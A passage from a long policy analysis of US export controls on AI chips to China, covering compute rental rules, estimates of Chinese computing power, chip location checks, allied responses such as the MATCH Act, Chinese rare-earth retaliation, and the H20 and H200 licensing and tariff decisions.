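| 5,000 | 700 | No | No | No |

A Chinese company might rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. This would not help much with training a large model, which needs closely linked chips, but it would work well for answering users' questions, because each data centre can answer some of them on its own. The rule also does not apply to chips in American data centres, because nobody has exported them.

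### May BIS regulate a computing service?

BIS can make a good case for applying the rule to shipments of new chips. It has long required licences for goods that the buyer will put to a forbidden use, and the rule adds one more such use.

BIS's case is weaker for chips that a data centre already owns. If the operator takes on a large Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips stay in the same rack and keep the same owner. This contradicts its earlier guidance that renting out computing power was a service outside the EAR. Congress has also not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported. A challenger would cite that support as evidence that BIS lacked the power, though an agency may support a bill simply to remove doubt.

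The new reading of the 2023 rule is even more vulnerable. It implies that some data centres have been breaking the law for three years while relying on BIS's guidance, and BIS wants them to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past projects "contestable". The phrase "for an entity" could plausibly cover a data centre built for a single Chinese customer, but companies could argue they had no fair warning.

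Data centres that already provide more than the permitted amount of computing to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. WilmerHale finds that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition this licence would lift. The stated penalty is that a data centre without one may "face future export restrictions". That threat could be enough to make data centres comply even if the rule's legal basis is weak, because a data centre that can't buy new Nvidia chips will soon lose customers. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

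### Adding up China's computing power

The same chip can easily be counted twice. A chip that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia can be in China or available to rent in Malaysia, but not both. A Huawei processor with a TSMC die counts as either domestic or diverted. It is simplest to count chips by location first, then move rented chips from the owner's total to the user's.

Epoch AI reports that documented smuggling cases involve nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself. Legal and domestic supply was therefore roughly 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Adding the smuggled chips gives a total of between 1.5 and 2.8 million H100e.

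The American side of the table is based on the assumption that American companies own three quarters of the 20 million H100e that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips provided worldwide.

| Millions of H100e, end of 2025 | Low smuggling | Median | High smuggling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal purchases and Chinese production | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Total in China | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
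| American companies' chips | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| American advantage | 10 times | 8 times | 5 times |

If Chinese companies also rented 500,000 H100e from American cloud companies, China would have access to 2.4 million in the median case and the Americans to 14.5 million. The American advantage would fall from eightfold to sixfold. If they rented the same amount from a Malaysian company, China's total would rise but the American total would not change.

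These totals are less reliable than they look. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100e from its worldwide figures because it had counted Oracle's chips twice, under both Oracle and "Other". The error was 5% of the world total but equal to about half of China's. The H100e measure also leaves out memory, the connections between chips, and the weaker software of Huawei's chips. For example, an H200 counts the same as an H100 although it has more and faster memory.

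The January 2026 licensing policy would allow China about 900,000 H200s, according to a CNAS estimate cited in *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia’s H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. These would add 900,000 H100e, nearly half of the median total for the end of 2025. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would add about a third of that total if Beijing let them in.

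American computing power is also growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had grown at that rate since 2022, about 12 million of the 20 million H100e would date from 2025, and sales in 2026 would be about 30 million, for a total of 50 million. Suppose American companies still own three quarters of this, and that China makes or smuggles another 500,000 H100e in 2026:

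| Scenario for the end of 2026 | Total in China (millions of H100e) | American advantage |
|---|---:|---:|
| No further sales of American chips | 2.4 | 16 times |
| The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong enter the mainland | 3.0 | 13 times |
| China receives all 900,000 H200s | 3.3 | 11 times |

These scenarios are illustrations and depend heavily on the assumed 500,000. But the American lead grows in all of them, because 900,000 H200s would be a large amount for China but only about 3% of a year's worldwide sales. That total is also rising fast. Shipments of Google's chips alone, by its partner Broadcom, reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as China's entire stock at the end of 2025.

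### What the gap has meant for Chinese models

A single training run uses a small part of a country's chips, which is partly why an eightfold gap in computing power doesn't make Chinese models eight times worse. DeepSeek reported that the final run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for China with slower connections. Those chips equal about 0.1% of China's estimated stock a year later. A company could have done the same run in about five months with 758 H100s, just above the new limit on renting.

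The final training run is only part of the computing a developer needs. Developers first test many ideas on smaller models, and afterwards they need chips to serve their users. The largest models also take more chip-hours to train than they used to. A run a hundred times as large as that of DeepSeek's V3 would occupy 100,000 H100s for almost four months. China had enough chips for this at the end of 2025, but they belonged to many companies and most were probably in use for other work.

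The shortage of advanced chips has limited the amount of work Chinese companies can do more than their ability to build a good model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. A company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and may have to delay a release or limit how many people can use its model.

Chinese companies seek out American chips even when domestic ones are available. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that most developers will prefer American chips for training for at least the next few years, because Chinese chips have buggy, poorly documented software. Developers can train on Chinese chips when they have to, but at a higher cost. Smuggling and renting probably matter more for Chinese AI than their share of total computing power suggests, since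 they provide the chips developers prefer for their hardest work.

### How to narrow the uncertainty

Researchers could learn the most from a complete record of who bought which chips. The November rule creates part of that record by requiring suppliers to report monthly on exempt shipments to the five countries, listing the product, quantity, computing power and end user. The reports don't cover the rest of the world, and a buyer can resell a chip after it is reported. Even so, inspectors with such a record would know what to look for.

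Inspectors don't need to check every chip. If 5% of the chips in a data centre are missing, the chance of finding at least one gap by checking n random serial numbers is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 60 serial numbers the chance is about 95%. The inspectors have to choose the numbers themselves from an independent sales record, and the operator must not be able to bring in chips from another site before they arrive. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave the checks to local salespeople, who have an interest in keeping the customer. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with the smugglers.

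Chips could also report their own location. Nvidia plans to require location checks for certain cloud customers abroad, according to Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate about tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, as Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports.

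One proposed method checks a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy, and a chip with no internet connection doesn't reply. Still, chips that have stopped replying would be a good place for inspectors to start.

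Location checks can't detect renting, because the rented chip is where it should be. Detecting it requires knowing who the data centre's customers are and how many chips each uses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs such a "know your customer" scheme even if it doesn't intend to block anyone, since it otherwise can't tell how much computing power China is using. The November rule makes sellers collect some of this information, but they only have to be able to provide it to BIS. If BIS required data centres to report the total they rent to Chinese companies, it could replace the 9 million ceiling with an actual figure.

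## How allied governments and China respond

Inspectors can count the chips in a Malaysian data centre only if Malaysia lets them in. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine a company that does business in the United States, but it can't search an office in the Netherlands or seize a machine at a Japanese port. It needs foreign police and customs officers to do that, and their governments decide which laws they enforce.

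American law also does not cover some inputs. The one-chip clause of December 2024 covers a Japanese etching machine but not Japanese photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that foundries spread on wafers, because a chemical contains no chips. The gaps were larger before the clause existed. During Donald Trump's first term, ASML had a Chinese buyer for one of its most advanced lithography machines. Washington could not block the sale because the machine's American content fell below the de minimis threshold, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch prime minister. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X, says that the Dutch licence lapsed and the machine was never shipped.

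American law now covers nearly every foreign-made chipmaking machine, and analysts disagree about whether Washington still needs its allies' consent to restrict sales. In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), Gregory Allen of CSIS says the controls must be multilateral, or other countries will fill the gap that American suppliers leave. Jordan Schneider answers that Dutch and Japanese consent is legally unnecessary. He says Washington could threaten violators with billion-dollar fines, and he thinks toolmakers couldn't remove American technology from their machines as satellite makers did from their satellites.

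Schneider is right about the law, and probably about the next few years. Later, an allied government that resents the control could pay its companies to find substitutes for American parts. A matching control removes that motive, because if Dutch law also forbids the sale, ASML can't sell the machine to China even if it contains no American parts.

### Match, tolerate or resist

An ally can match the American control with one of its own. It can tolerate the control by passing no law and letting its companies obey it. Or it can resist, either by forbidding its companies to obey or by helping them escape American law. The table gives invented payoffs in billions of dollars a year, compared with having no control.

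| Ally's choice | Washington's response | Ally | United States |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Match | Exempts the ally from its own rule | −2 | +4 |
| Tolerate | Enforces its own rule | −2.5 | +3 |
| Resist | Backs down | 0 | −1 |
| Resist | Punishes the ally's companies | −5 | −2 |

An ally that matches the control loses $3 billion of income from China and gains security worth $1 billion. If it tolerates the control, American officials decide on the licences and refuse some sales that the ally would have allowed, which costs the ally another $0.5 billion. The United States does best when the ally's officials help with enforcement. If Washington backs down, the ally's companies take Chinese sales from American toolmakers, and if it punishes those companies, American chip designers lose some of their suppliers.

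The ally does better by resisting if it thinks the chance of punishment is below 40%, because a 40% chance of losing $5 billion has an expected cost of $2 billion, the same as matching the control. In a single dispute Washington would rather back down than punish, and the ally knows that, so the threat depends on Washington's reputation. China can also change the ally's choice by making open cooperation cost it another $1 billion. Matching then costs $3 billion in all, and the ally prefers to keep quiet and tolerate the control.

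### The pipeline and the propellers

During the Cold War, the United States coordinated export controls with its allies through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), starting in 1949. Its members came to include Japan and most of NATO. They met in Paris to agree on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, but no treaty bound them. CoCom closed in 1994.

The worst dispute, in 1982, was over a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence, even if they had already signed contracts. European manufacturers were building the pipeline's turbines around rotors designed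 by General Electric, so the ban covered them through an American input, much as the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) does today.

The allies resisted. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texan company, to deliver its compressors. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid companies to comply with the American order. In a related case, a court in The Hague told another American-owned company to honour its Soviet contract, and found no basis in international law for the American claim. Washington cut off several of the companies from American goods, but in November 1982 it lifted the ban in return for little more than promises to study East–West trade. The gas began to flow in 1984.

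The companies might well have obeyed if their governments had not intervened. A company weighing an American penalty against a lost sale must reconsider when its own government threatens to penalize it for obeying. But such orders don't always work. A 1996 European Union law forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, yet most large European companies left Iran when the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, because they valued the American market more than they feared their own governments.

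In the Toshiba–Kongsberg case, the allies had adopted the same control as the United States but failed to enforce it. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the equipment that controlled them. A shipyard in Leningrad used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers. CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, but Toshiba Machine got a Japanese export licence by describing the machines as a simpler type. After the scandal broke in 1987, Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from selling in the United States for three years, and Japan raised its penalties and hired more inspectors. It is less certain how much the machines helped to make Soviet submarines quieter, since the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

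*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom in the Texas National Security Review, adds that Toshiba had turned the Soviet buyers away until it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment. Each member's willingness to refuse sales depended on the others doing the same, and Washington set a poor example. There were thousands of exceptions to the CoCom lists each year in the 1970s, and one allowed an American company to sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved Soviet missiles.

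The study predicts that today's controls will be harder to sustain than those of the Cold War, because China worries America's allies less than the Soviet Union did and buys far more from them. That seems right about allied governments but may be too pessimistic about allied companies, since the few firms that make the most advanced chipmaking equipment all need American parts.

### Exemptions for allies with their own controls

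The December 2024 equipment rules gave allies a reason to match. BIS claimed authority over foreign-made machines and then exempted machines from certain countries. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes the result as a set of exceptions that depend on equivalent controls:

| Countries | Position in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Netherlands, Japan | Exempt, with equipment controls of their own |
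| Germany | Exempt, but at risk of losing the exemption if it did not align |
| Allies that make no chipmaking equipment | Exempt, with little practical effect |
| South Korea, Singapore | American licence required until they adopt equivalent controls |
| Taiwan, Malaysia, Israel | American licence required, and on neither list of exempt partners |

The exemption depends on where the machine ships from as well as who makes it. Tokyo Electron can ship a machine to China from Japan under Japanese rules, but it needs an American licence to ship the same machine from Malaysia, as Allen explains in Welch and Schneider.

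BIS had already used this method on the Netherlands. In October 2023 it set a zero de minimis threshold for certain lithography machines, which put two older ASML models under American licensing. The Dutch government regained licensing authority over those models by extending its own controls to them, roughly as Washington wanted. In September 2024 ASML announced that it would apply for the licences in The Hague instead of Washington.

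South Korea came closer to tolerating the American controls. It had no matching control when the American rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect, and left Samsung and SK Hynix to comply. Both companies also need American permission to bring new equipment into their memory factories in China, so they had a lot to lose by disobeying.

### What allied law allows

Allied governments have the power to control chipmaking equipment, but their laws are narrower than the American ones. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* finds that none of them has a real equivalent of the FDPR. Most built their systems around the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor. Adding an item to its control list requires consensus among the members, which include Russia, and can take three years.

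- **The Netherlands** can add items on its own under Article 9 of the EU's export control regulation, which allows national measures for public security. It did so for chipmaking equipment in June 2023. But neither it nor the EU has an equivalent of the Entity List, so singling out a Chinese company would require sanctions.
- **Japan** used a 1949 law on foreign exchange and trade to require licences for 23 types of equipment in 2023. Its list of restricted buyers covers only those linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.
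- **South Korea** can control additional items and restrict particular buyers, though its powers over buyers are weaker than BIS's.
- **Taiwan** has similar powers and is the only one of the four with something close to a China-wide control on advanced chips. CSIS found in early 2025 that no ally had publicly listed Chinese AI or chip companies, but Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list that June.

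These laws seldom name China. The Dutch rule requires a licence to export listed machines anywhere outside the EU, and Dutch officials then refuse the Chinese applications they consider dangerous. Two countries with identical lists can therefore have very different controls, and the US government can read the lists but has to trust how each country makes its licensing decisions.

### The MATCH Act

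A bill in Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would rely less on that trust by setting a deadline. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would give American agencies 90 days to identify the Chinese factories that make advanced chips and the equipment that China cannot make in quantity at a comparable standard. Allies would then have to require licences for that equipment throughout China and presume denial for almost anything bound for those factories. They could use other controls if these had "the same practical effect".

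If an ally has not done this within 240 days, extendable once by 60 days, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to its equipment. The bill's suggested methods include ending existing exemptions and limiting the use of American components. ASML's light sources from San Diego would be an obvious candidate for such limits. The department could lift the controls once the ally complies, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakens its rules or its licensing. The act would expire after five years.

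The Senate's version allows only 150 days, plus an extension of up to 90, according to Amuse on X. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators had softened one provision so that foreign companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so. If the bill becomes law by the end of December 2026, the deadline will fall around the end of May or the end of August 2027, depending on which version survives.

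The Dutch government wants Congress to drop the bill. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). German firms make the optics and lasers for ASML's machines. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, insisted that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026).

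Šefčovič's claim may be true of machines that European law already restricts, but the bill mainly covers unrestricted ones. China accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, and some of them make AI chips. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports these figures but opposes the bill. It warns that China uses the same kinds of machine to make two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which cars and household electronics need. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, and a wider ban would give them more customers.

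The best argument for the bill is that it makes punishment nearly certain, so in the payoff table resisting would cost the ally $5 billion instead of perhaps nothing. The newsletter objects that a president who must impose the control can't accept an offer that is good but incomplete. If the Dutch parliament cannot pass a satisfactory rule in time, or would rather suffer than appear to give in, the result is the worst outcome for the alliance. European governments did accept harm to their own companies in 1982, but they were defending a gas supply they badly wanted. The Dutch, by contrast, already restrict ASML's best machines and are arguing mostly about who decides on the rest.

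### China's version of the American tests

China has built a similar set of rules. Its 2020 Export Control Law covers goods containing controlled Chinese components when they are re-exported from a third country. Kumar (2026), in *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare*, compares this to the FDPR, but a test based on components is closer to the de minimis rule. On 9 October 2025, Beijing announced rare earth controls that included close counterparts of both American rules.

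Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Small amounts of some of them make magnets that keep their strength at high temperatures, and chipmaking machines, cars and missiles all use such magnets. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. The October rule required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before shipping certain goods from one foreign country to another, on either of two grounds:

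| | American rules | China's rule of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Content test | Controlled American content above 25% of the value for most destinations, or above zero for some items | Listed Chinese rare-earth materials worth at least 0.1% of the value |
| Production test | Specified American technology, software or equipment | Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths, or for making magnets |
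| Foreign goods covered | Depends on the rule, from listed items to any product | Listed rare-earth goods, including magnets |
| Companies owned by listed firms | Covered at 50% ownership (suspended) | Covered at 50% ownership (suspended) |

Suppose a German company sells a toolmaker in the United States a $50 magnet containing 10 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. The Chinese share is 0.2%, above China's 0.1% threshold, so the sale would need a licence from Beijing. Under the ordinary American threshold of 25%, the magnet could contain $12.50 worth without needing a licence. The Chinese threshold is therefore 250 times stricter, though slightly looser than the zero threshold for chipmaking machines.

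Beijing said it would decide case by case on licences for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below and for AI with potential military uses, and would generally refuse foreign military users. China cannot inspect a German magnet factory, just as BIS cannot inspect a Chinese foundry, so it too would depend on foreign companies obeying because they need the next delivery. Beijing could put pressure on foreign companies quickly because a factory uses up its magnets, whereas a foundry that loses an American supplier can at least keep running the machines it has.

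The two tests for foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December 2025, but Beijing suspended them in November. No company has yet had to comply with them.

### The bargains of 2025 and 2026

Washington and Beijing had already traded one control for another that summer. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China began to require licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them, and some carmakers soon ran short. In late May BIS told the main suppliers of chip design (EDA) software to stop selling to China without a licence, then withdrew the order in early July. *Hard Then, Harder Now* links the reversal to a Chinese promise to relax the mineral controls, and warns that a control loses its security purpose once it becomes something to trade.

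China also had leverage over Synopsys, one of the software companies, which needed approval from China's competition regulator to buy Ansys, an American maker of engineering software. Kumar points out that the approval came only after Washington had eased the software curbs. The same regulator reopened its review of an old Nvidia acquisition a week after the American controls of December 2024. It accuses Nvidia of breaking a promise to keep supplying Chinese customers, though the American controls had made that promise impossible to keep.

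EDA software is among the American inputs that China would find hardest to replace, and the suppliers complied with the ban within days. Washington lifted it after about five weeks. It may have imposed the ban only to get China to resume magnet exports, and planned to lift it once that happened. The public record is also consistent with Washington wanting to hold back Chinese chip design, in which case it gave up one of its best tools.

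A larger exchange began on 29 September 2025, when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which covers firms at least half-owned by listed companies. According to Mondaq, if one of the owners is subject to an FDPR, the affiliate is too, even if that owner has the smaller stake. A seller who knows that a listed firm owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out the size of the stake or apply for a licence.

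The rule would have covered companies such as Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips with a listed Chinese parent, Wingtech. The day after the rule appeared, the Dutch government took powers to block Nexperia's decisions, citing concerns about its management. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned that they would have to halt production. The Dutch government denied that it had acted for Washington. The United States and China both had a part in the dispute, which soon hurt an allied country's industry.

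China announced its rare-earth rule ten days after the Affiliates Rule. It was too elaborate to draft in that time, so Chinese officials had probably prepared it earlier and waited for an occasion to use it. On 30 October, the American and Chinese presidents agreed in Busan, South Korea, to suspend both rules for a year. In September 2026 their governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027, and BIS formally extended its own suspension on 5 November. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS has not repealed the rule and can bring it back without further notice.

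Because of the suspension, BIS must again name each subsidiary of a listed company before the listing covers it, which took about two years for Inspur's subsidiaries. A subsidiary can buy whatever the other rules allow until BIS names it.

### How far retaliation limits a control

The earlier condition for denying a chip assumed that the target country does not retaliate. If retaliation costs the home country R in total and the control denies N chips, the condition becomes:

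(1 − r) × D > (1 + w) × s × P + R ÷ N

Suppose China's retaliation costs the United States $10 billion and the control denies China a million chips, so retaliation costs $10,000 per chip denied (R ÷ N). With 30% replacement and no extra political weight on suppliers, the security value needed to justify denying the $30,000 American-designed chip rises from $34,300 to about $48,600, and for the $10,000 Chinese-designed chip it rises from $710 to $15,000. Retaliation therefore matters most for controls that seemed to cost almost nothing because American suppliers earned so little from the product. The ban on EDA software was one such control, since annual EDA sales are a small fraction of world spending on chipmaking equipment.

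Retaliation can evidently stop an export control even when the control's legal reach is complete. American law fully covered sales of chip-design (EDA) software, and BIS had written the Affiliates Rule to take effect at once. Washington gave up the EDA restrictions and the rule, each within about six weeks.

Chinese pressure has not stopped every control. The China-wide restrictions on chipmaking equipment and HBM stayed in place after both bargains, even though Washington has also used sales of some AI chips as a concession. In November 2026, with the truce still in force, BIS issued its rule on rented computing. Beijing may find it easier to get a new control reversed, before Washington has committed itself, than one that has lasted for years. Two cases are too few to be sure, and American officials may instead have valued the older controls more.

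China's threat also weakens with use, for the same reason as America's. After China held back rare earths from Japan in 2010, Japan paid for an Australian mine and cut its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90% to about 60%. But it still gets almost all of its dysprosium and terbium, the metals that keep magnets working when they are hot, from China. Until other countries can refine those two metals in quantity, Washington will have to expect another magnet shortage if it brings back the Affiliates Rule.

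## When domestic politics weakens or strengthens the controls

The US government can also drop a control because of domestic pressure. In April 2025 it restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under earlier rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter for unsold chips and for supplies it had promised to buy, according to RCR Wireless News' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025). The charge was large because the H20 had few customers outside China.

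If the restriction made Americans safer by an amount worth $10 billion, the benefit would be about $30 per person, and few people would write to their senator over $30. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to lose. The benefit is also hard to observe. Nvidia's loss appeared in its accounts within weeks, but nobody can identify the better model that a Chinese laboratory would have trained with more chips.

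Lobbying costs little compared with the sales at stake. Senator Jim Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million in 2025 fighting one of his bills (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Nvidia's licensed sales to China later reached $2.4 billion in a quarter. If half of that was profit, raising the chance of keeping one quarter's sales by about 0.4 percentage points would have covered the campaign's cost.

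The government has its own reasons to approve sales. It can collect money from them or offer them to Beijing in trade talks. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, is also responsible for promoting American exports.

### Who wants tighter controls

Some companies have a lot to gain from controls, so the controls may not weaken as steadily as Olson's argument suggests. When AI chips are scarce, American buyers can get more of them if Nvidia sells fewer to China. Banks's bill, the Gain AI Act, would have given American companies first claim on advanced chips. Microsoft publicly backed it, and Amazon's cloud division reportedly did so in private. Their interest in such a rule will probably fade when the shortage ends.

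AI developers gain if their Chinese competitors have fewer chips. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, supports a ban on chip sales to China. His reasons concern American security and China's chip industry, but the ban would also help his company.

Members of Congress don't have to negotiate with Beijing, and most have no large chip company in their district, so they risk little by voting against sales. Both parties attacked Nvidia at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, called export controls a rare subject on which the parties agree (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of putting profit before national security.

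A scandal can also make the harm visible to voters, who can understand that smugglers sent American chips to China even if they have never heard of a presumption of denial.

### The H20 reversal and the 15% payment

The H20 restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025, after Huang met President Trump, officials assured Nvidia that it would get licences. Sims reports in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision by saying the H20 was no longer Nvidia's fastest chip. But that was already true in April, so it can't explain the reversal.

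RCR Wireless News reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the controls a "negotiating chip" in the trade talks. Washington had lifted its ban on chip design software about two weeks earlier, in the same round of bargaining. Nvidia's lobbying and the talks both pushed towards a reversal, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from the chips it had agreed to license for sale in China. Nvidia told investors that officials expected the payment but had published no regulation requiring it. Such a regulation would have been hard to write, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application.

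The payment brought in very little, if anything. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025. The government's 15% share of that would have been $7.5 million.

### The H200 decision

The next dispute was over the H200, which has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. In November 2025 Lutnick told Bloomberg that the decision on selling it to China was Trump's, so Huang had to persuade only Trump. *Trump to decide if China can buy Nvidia's H200 chip* (Combs, 2025) quotes Lutnick as saying that Huang had "a good reason" to want the sales but many others urged caution.

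Trump announced in December that he would allow the sales. Around the same time, congressional negotiators dropped the Gain AI Act from the annual defence act, after a lobbying campaign that Nvidia led and the White House backed.

According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had reportedly concluded that selling the H200 to China could slow its effort to develop its own chips while newer American designs remained unavailable to it. A policy of selling only older chips allows sales of more powerful chips as each new generation comes out. The H200 is now two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, and Blackwell chips such as the B200 will be two generations behind once Nvidia releases Rubin's successor.

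BIS put the decision into a rule on 13 January 2026. Mondaq (2026) sets out the conditions for a licence:

- The total computing power of the chips sent to China and Macau must be less than half of that shipped to customers in the United States.
- The seller must certify that the sale won't delay any American order or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
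- The Chinese buyer must have procedures to keep forbidden users from renting the chips, and the seller must identify remote users in China, Russia and six other places.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must check the chips' performance.

The first two conditions offer American buyers some of what the Gain AI Act would have given them, but leave enforcement to BIS. The promise about foundry capacity is hard to make during a shortage, because an H200 uses packaging and memory that could go into newer chips.

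The 50% limit is probably close to a fixed quota. If American customers have bought 1.8 million H200s, China can receive just under 900,000. As American customers move to newer chips, their H200 total will barely grow, so China's allowance will barely grow either.

### How the 25% charge works

Trump had said that 25% of H200 sales would go to the United States. On 14 January he introduced a 25% tariff on certain imported AI chips under a law that lets the president restrict imports for national security reasons. Suppose an H200 has a customs value of $30,000:

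1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia ships it to the United States, because the licence requires a test there.
3. The importer pays a tariff of $7,500 when the chip enters the country.
4. The laboratory tests the chip.
5. Nvidia exports the chip to China, and the government keeps the $7,500.

Under American customs law, the government normally refunds most of the duty on imported goods that are later exported, so it can keep the money only if the refund doesn't apply.

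Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, describe the charge as a 25% cut of revenue under the BIS rule. Mondaq places it in the president's separate tariff proclamation, which taxes the value of the import. The difference could be large. For a chip sold to a Chinese buyer for $30,000, the tariff is $7,500 if customs officers use that price, but only $1,250 if they use the price Nvidia pays to have the chip made, say $5,000. Customs law can allow the lower figure because it generally leaves design work done in the United States out of an import's value.

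### Is it an export tax?

In practice the tariff works much like a tax on exports to China. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, the public sector, and many consumer and industrial uses, so most of the chips it applies to will be re-exported. A seller can avoid the tariff on an H200 for a customer in Japan by shipping it there directly from Taiwan, but the testing requirement rules out that route for chips bound for China.

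The technical limits are also narrow. The tariff covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory speed between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls within both ranges, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800. A second pair of ranges covers AMD's comparable chip, the MI325X.

Under the Constitution, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because shippers paid according to the value of their cargo rather than the port services they used. A challenger could argue that the 25% tariff, whatever the government calls it, also depends on the value of goods about to leave the country.

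The government could reply that the importer owes the tariff on arrival, before the export begins, and that the Constitution allows taxes on imports. The tariff would also apply to a chip that stayed in the United States for a use outside the exemptions. This is a reasonable defence of the tariff's legal form, but it doesn't explain why so many of the chips that stay are exempt.

The constitutional ban on export taxes may not have applied to the 15% payment on H20 sales, because a chip that went directly from Taiwan to China was not exported from any American state. Sending H200s through the United States gives the government a customs checkpoint and its usual power to collect tariffs, but it also turns the sales into American exports. The courts may never decide whether these charges are constitutional, because the companies best placed to sue need BIS to approve their licences.

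The tariff may also make the government more willing to approve sales. In the earlier example, American suppliers earned $24,000 from a $30,000 chip, so with 30% replacement, denying the sale was worthwhile only if the chip's security value exceeded $34,300. If the Chinese buyer pays the $7,500 tariff on top of the price, American income rises to $31,500 and the threshold rises to $45,000. If Nvidia pays the tariff out of its margin, total American income stays the same, but the government receives part of it.

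The money alone gives the government little reason to approve sales. If it collected $7,500 on each of the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026, it would receive $6.6 billion, or about 0.1% of a year's federal revenue. But officials can point to the payment when critics ask what Americans gain from the sales.

### Few of the licensed chips reached Chinese buyers

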